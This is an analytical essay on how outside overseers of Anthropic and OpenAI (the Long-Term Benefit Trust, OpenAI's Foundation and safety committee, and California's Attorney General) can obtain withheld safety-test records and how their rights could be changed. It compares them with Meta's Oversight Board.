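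Overseers also can't rely on an agreed standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies rarely make claims about safety that others can cleanly verify. A trustee who hears that the risk is "low" therefore learns only that somebody thinks so, whereas a city council that hears a bridge passed inspection knows roughly what the inspector checked.

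Overseers who cannot see secret material can rely on an expert who has seen all of it. METR could tell the trustees what it concluded and how confident it was, and Anthropic would not have to show its methods to anyone else. This would work well for most secrets, provided METR could speak to the trustees without Anthropic editing its answers. It would work less well when experts disagree about what the evidence means. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. Trustees who heard only the conclusion would not learn of the disagreement, in which they might have sided with the minority.

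At least one trustee and one analyst who works for the trustees should be able to see anything Anthropic can lawfully show them. Kolter and Christiano should have the same access at OpenAI. The other members don't need the technical details, but each company should give them a dated list of what it has withheld and why, so that they know what to ask the members who have access.

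## What happens when information is refused or the rights are changed

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. Its overseers ask for the full records of the model's worst test runs, and a manager replies that the summary they already have is enough. The table lists what each body could do next, and the times in it are rough estimates.

| Step | Anthropic's trustees | OpenAI's committee or the Foundation | Likely time |
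|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Anthropic decides first whether it is reasonable | The Foundation's board decides what it reasonably needs | Days, if managers cooperate |
| Press the directors | The Trust's directors can demand the records themselves | Nine Foundation directors already sit on the company's board | Days |
| Withhold an approval | Only for a risk report that relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument | For anything that needs the committee's approval | Immediate |
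| Replace directors | Four of seven seats | Every seat | A day to remove them, months to find good successors |
| Sue | Under the contract, or for books and records | The same, and California can sue the Foundation | Months |

### If Anthropic refuses its trustees

The trustees should first ask again in writing, name the ground on which they think Anthropic refused, and offer to accept redactions. This takes almost no effort, and a manager who refused out of habit may agree when asked for a reason. But no published term sets a deadline for the answer, so Anthropic could spend all three weeks considering the request.

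The trustees could then call Reed Hastings or another director they elected. If the director couldn't get the records from the managers, the board could order the managers to hand them over. With the board as it stood in October, that vote might split three to three, and Dario Amodei would ordinarily break the tie.

Removing a director without a successor ready would make this worse, because it would leave two Trust directors facing three others. The trustees would do better to fill their vacant seat, which would give them four votes to three. They found no one for it between May and early October, so they are unlikely to fill it in three weeks unless they already have a candidate. They may also need someone else's agreement, because one of the Trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

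A lawsuit against Anthropic would be slower still, and the trustees might have to ask the company to fund it as a "resource" under their contract. Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear urgent cases within weeks, but the trustees would have to persuade a judge that waiting would do serious harm, without having seen the records that might prove it.

If managers are determined to refuse, the trustees probably can't get the records before the release. They can respond afterward by electing directors who will not tolerate another refusal.

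### If OpenAI Group refuses the committee

The Safety and Security Committee is much better placed, as long as the release needs its approval. It can withhold approval until it gets the records, and the delay hurts the company more than the committee. This gives managers who want to launch on time a strong reason to send the records.

If the dispute is about something else, such as an incident during training, the committee may not have an approval it can withhold. The Foundation's board could decide that it needs the records under the Support and Services Agreement. If managers still refused, the board would have to sue or start removing OpenAI Group's directors.

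OpenAI's directors used a power of this kind in November 2023, when they fired Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after what Stokel-Walker calls an unprecedented employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Nobody seriously disputed their legal power to fire him, but they lost because the company could not run without its staff and investors.

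The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave the public little detail. A Foundation that removed directors over missing test records would also struggle to explain its decision in public, because the records would be confidential and the Foundation might not have read them. It would need a simpler complaint that it could make publicly, for example that it had asked for a named document on three dates and the company had refused each time.

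### What California can do

The California Attorney General can also put pressure on OpenAI and does not depend on its staff or investors. Under paragraph 18 of the memorandum, senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the Attorney General's office quarterly, and more often as needed, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

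These meetings give the state a regular chance to ask whether the company has refused the Foundation anything. But the paragraph does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. Unless the state asks for Zico Kolter, its officials could hear about safety only from the company's managers and from Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board.

Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

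- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission in its charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of its Class N stock in some other way
- moving either organization's headquarters out of California

Under paragraph 20, the notice must include all material facts. If anything required is missing, the notice does not count as filed, so the 21 days apparently do not start. The Attorney General can request more information and must receive it promptly. The state can also hire experts to review the transaction and bill the Foundation for reasonable costs.

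This is the best rule on missing information in either company's arrangements, because the delay falls on the party that leaves something out. But it covers only those four events, and it would not let the Attorney General hire an expert at the Foundation's expense to examine a withheld test log. The committee could use the same idea by treating a request to approve a release as incomplete until the full test records arrive.

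The memorandum does not expressly give the Attorney General a veto over the four events. An Attorney General who objected would have to negotiate or go to court, and under paragraph 24 disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Kolter is not a party to the memorandum, so he could not sue under it if the company left him out of a board mailing. California could sue the Foundation for failing to make OpenAI Group send him the papers. A lawsuit would take months, but a letter threatening one might work in a week, since OpenAI is unlikely to want the state's lawyers reading its internal emails.

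California's Attorney General also has powers outside the memorandum. State law gives the office primary responsibility for supervising charities that operate or hold assets in California, and the memorandum reserves all of the office's rights. Delaware's Attorney General has largely similar terms.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's trustees have no comparable ally. Morley and colleagues name the company and certain long-standing stockholders as enforcers, but their role is to hold the trustees, not the company, to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic would therefore still be one of the enforcers if it refused to give the trustees a test log.

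Stockholders with the power to enforce the trust could also cause problems for the trustees. The lawyers describe the threshold for enforcement as a percentage of the company's equity and don't mention votes. Zinner reports that after the offering Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. Their Class N shares have no general vote, but under the lawyers' wording they might still count toward the threshold. The lawyers also say the trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission. A large investor could therefore argue that trustees who kept delaying releases to get more evidence were neglecting the profit half of their job. It could also sue trustees who never asked for evidence, although Google seems unlikely to do so.

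No public official appears to have a defined role. State attorneys general supervise charities, but the Trust seems to be a noncharitable purpose trust, so no official has an equivalent of California's access to meetings, notices and experts. Now that the shares are listed, securities regulators could act if Anthropic misled investors about how the Trust works. Such action would protect people who bought the stock, and any benefit to the trustees would be incidental.

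### Changing the Trust without its trustees

The trustees could also lose their right to information altogether. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to make amendments that materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

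The option for trustees and directors has presumably expired, since Zinner dates the Trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026. The supermajority option is the one that threatens the trustees. The same process applies to Anthropic's charter, the Trust's own rules and what the lawyers call the "key agreements" between the two sides. The contract on information is very likely one of those agreements. If so, stockholders could narrow or abolish the trustees' request right without any trustee's consent.

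The size of the supermajority is less clear. The lawyers gave no percentage, saying only that it grows over time. According to an automated fact check on the Longterm Wiki, it was 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding the Trust's stock and nonvoting preferred stock, with an alternative involving majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. That source is weak, and the figure is out of date. loops found no stockholder override in the September 2026 certificate, which required the Trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, and so presumed that the override was in the trust agreement. The current threshold is therefore most likely in the trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October, or in the charter that took effect with the share offering.

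Anthropic's October filing establishes which classes vote on what. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, so these classes should now be in force.

| Class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of general votes, shared among them |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one |
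| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Trust's directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Only Class A and Class N shares have a claim on profits. Popular AI explains that selling more Class A stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

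The founders' share alone is not a supermajority. If amending the Trust took 75% of the general vote, they would also need about half of the Class A votes, and at 85% they would need about 70%. But nobody else could reach either threshold without the founders. This is a large change from 2023, when AI Lab Watch could reasonably worry that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could easily assemble a supermajority. By this calculation, those investors now have no general votes.

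The arithmetic assumes that an amendment goes to the general vote, but it may not. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections." The two accounts are consistent if changing the Trust requires, among other conditions, the employees' consent through Class E.

If so, it is unclear how good a check the employees would be. They know far more about the company's safety work than public stockholders do, and some of them would object loudly to weakening the Trust. But most of them presumably own Anthropic stock, and OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023. Their reaction would depend heavily on how the founders explained the change.

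The founders are a more obvious problem. Dario Amodei approves Anthropic's risk reports together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, so he is one of the people most likely to argue with the trustees about evidence. He also belongs to the founders' company, so he would help cast the largest vote on whether the trustees keep their right to that evidence.

Anthropic can change its structure quickly when its insiders agree. In September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company was still asking stockholders to approve the founders' special shares. By November 20, its IPO had closed. That interval is about as long as the Court of Chancery aims to spend on a books-and-records case.

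### After the founders leave

Anthropic's founders lose their voting control once the number of them still at the company has been below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Trust's power has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after the founders' control ends.

The Trust might find directors harder to replace by then. According to a Reuters story in KSL, once the founders' stock is gone, the board will divide into three similar-sized groups serving three-year terms. Boards adopt this structure to slow down hostile takeovers, but it could also slow down the trustees if it applies to the Trust's directors. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors of such a board only for cause, though a charter can provide otherwise. A trustee who suspected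 that a director was ignoring bad test results might then have to prove misconduct or wait up to three years. Anthropic may have written an exception for the Trust, since it describes the Trust as having a general power to remove its directors.

The filing also covers the possibility that the Trust's stock ceases to exist or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, which formally preserve the company's purpose but would not replace the trustees' right to ask questions.

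### A safeguard against the trustees

Anthropic's lawyers defend the override as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The argument has some force, because the trustees choose their own successors, have no term limits and own no stock. If a few of them became incompetent or used their seats to pursue a private cause, ordinary stockholders could not vote them out. The company told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change," which is a sensible aim for rules that may have to last for decades.

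AI Lab Watch accepts part of this. It does not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and it says another group might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate. It objects to the secrecy about the thresholds, and to the effect on trustees of knowing that stockholders could overrule them. An override can weaken the Trust even if nobody uses it, because a trustee who expects to lose a fight over test records may decide not to ask for them.

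Somebody should be able to remove the trustees, but the present arrangement seems to protect against the wrong danger. Bad trustees can do serious damage only through the directors they elect, and that takes time. An override aimed at misconduct could therefore take effect after six months and require a public explanation. It could also leave the trustees' right to information intact, because trustees can't do the company much harm by reading test results. If founders and employees can cut that right during an argument about a release, the override protects managers from questions.

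### Changing the Foundation's rights

OpenAI Group cannot easily weaken the Foundation's rights on its own. Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum requires the Foundation's written approval for any charter or bylaw change that disproportionately harms the Class N stock. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's consent to end the Support and Services Agreement. The memorandum lasts until both the Foundation and the Attorney General agree in writing to end it, although a future Attorney General might be more willing to agree.

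The Foundation's own consent is a weak safeguard, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Attorney General must receive any material amendment to the contract on the committee's approval right, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Paragraph 13 contains no similar duty for the Support and Services Agreement. The two boards could agree to narrow the meaning of "resources" in that agreement to exclude test records, and the Attorney General might not learn of it unless someone asked at a quarterly meeting.

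Kolter's right to observe board meetings might be easier to remove. If it is in the bylaws, the company could argue that removing it harms him as committee chair, not the Foundation "in its capacity as a holder of Class N Common Stock." The memorandum would still require the right, so California could object.

The Foundation's board also decides whether to keep the Class N stock. Giving it up would end the Foundation's power over directors and the consent rights in paragraph 7. Under the memorandum's wording, the committee's approval right, Kolter's access and the support agreement do not depend on the stock, but the Foundation would have trouble insisting on them if it could no longer remove directors.

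A share offering would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because new investors would dilute its share of the profits but not its power to appoint directors. OpenAI would probably need the Foundation's approval to issue shares that carried votes on directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock. That would give the Foundation an unusually good chance to bargain, and it could make faster incident reports a condition of its approval. OpenAI might also have to publish some of its governing contracts, as Anthropic did when it filed the trust agreement.

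### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, whose outside experts review the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has had longer to test a right to ask questions. Its charter lets it request information reasonably required for its deliberations, which is close to the wording of the Anthropic trustees' right.

Meta's Oversight Board is backed by a trust under the same Delaware law as Anthropic's. The Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) includes the full agreement. Meta cannot revoke the trust, and can amend it only together with the individual trustees and a corporate trustee. The amendment clause has no equivalent of Anthropic's stockholder override. Meta's leverage is money, because the agreement requires no one to contribute further funds except under two specified sections. A company can therefore leave its overseers' rights unchanged but withhold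 the money they need to use those rights.

Facebook's Oversight Board publishes how often the company refuses to answer its questions. In its May 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension, the board reported that it had asked Facebook 46 questions, and that the company had declined to answer seven and only partly answered two. The board's first transparency report, published that October, shows that for decisions published through June, Facebook answered 130 of 156 questions, partly answered 12 and declined to answer 14.

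Facebook fully answered 83% of the board's questions, but its worst failure, over a program called cross-check, did not show up as a refusal. The program gave posts by prominent users extra review before Facebook removed them. Facebook did not mention it when sending the Trump case to the board. When the board asked whether Trump's account got different treatment, Facebook disclosed cross-check and later said that it covered only "a small number of decisions." In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal, using leaked documents, reported that the program covered millions of users. The board then complained publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming."

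In response to the complaint, Facebook conceded that its phrase could mislead, agreed to share documents about the program and asked the board to review it. The board published its criticisms in December 2022, and Meta agreed the following March to adopt most of the recommendations at least in part. The leak probably mattered more than the board's statistics, since the board had not discovered the program's size by asking. But the board's published complaint gave Meta a specific failure to answer for. The whole process took about a year and a half, which would be far too slow for a dispute about one AI model.

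Anthropic's trustees could adopt the practice in their next public commentary by reporting how many requests they made, how many Anthropic refused and on what grounds. Kolter's committee could do the same for OpenAI. The totals would not reveal anything competitors could copy. Managers would know before refusing a request that the refusal would be counted publicly, and stockholders asked to weaken the trustees' rights could see how the company had handled the trustees' requests so far.
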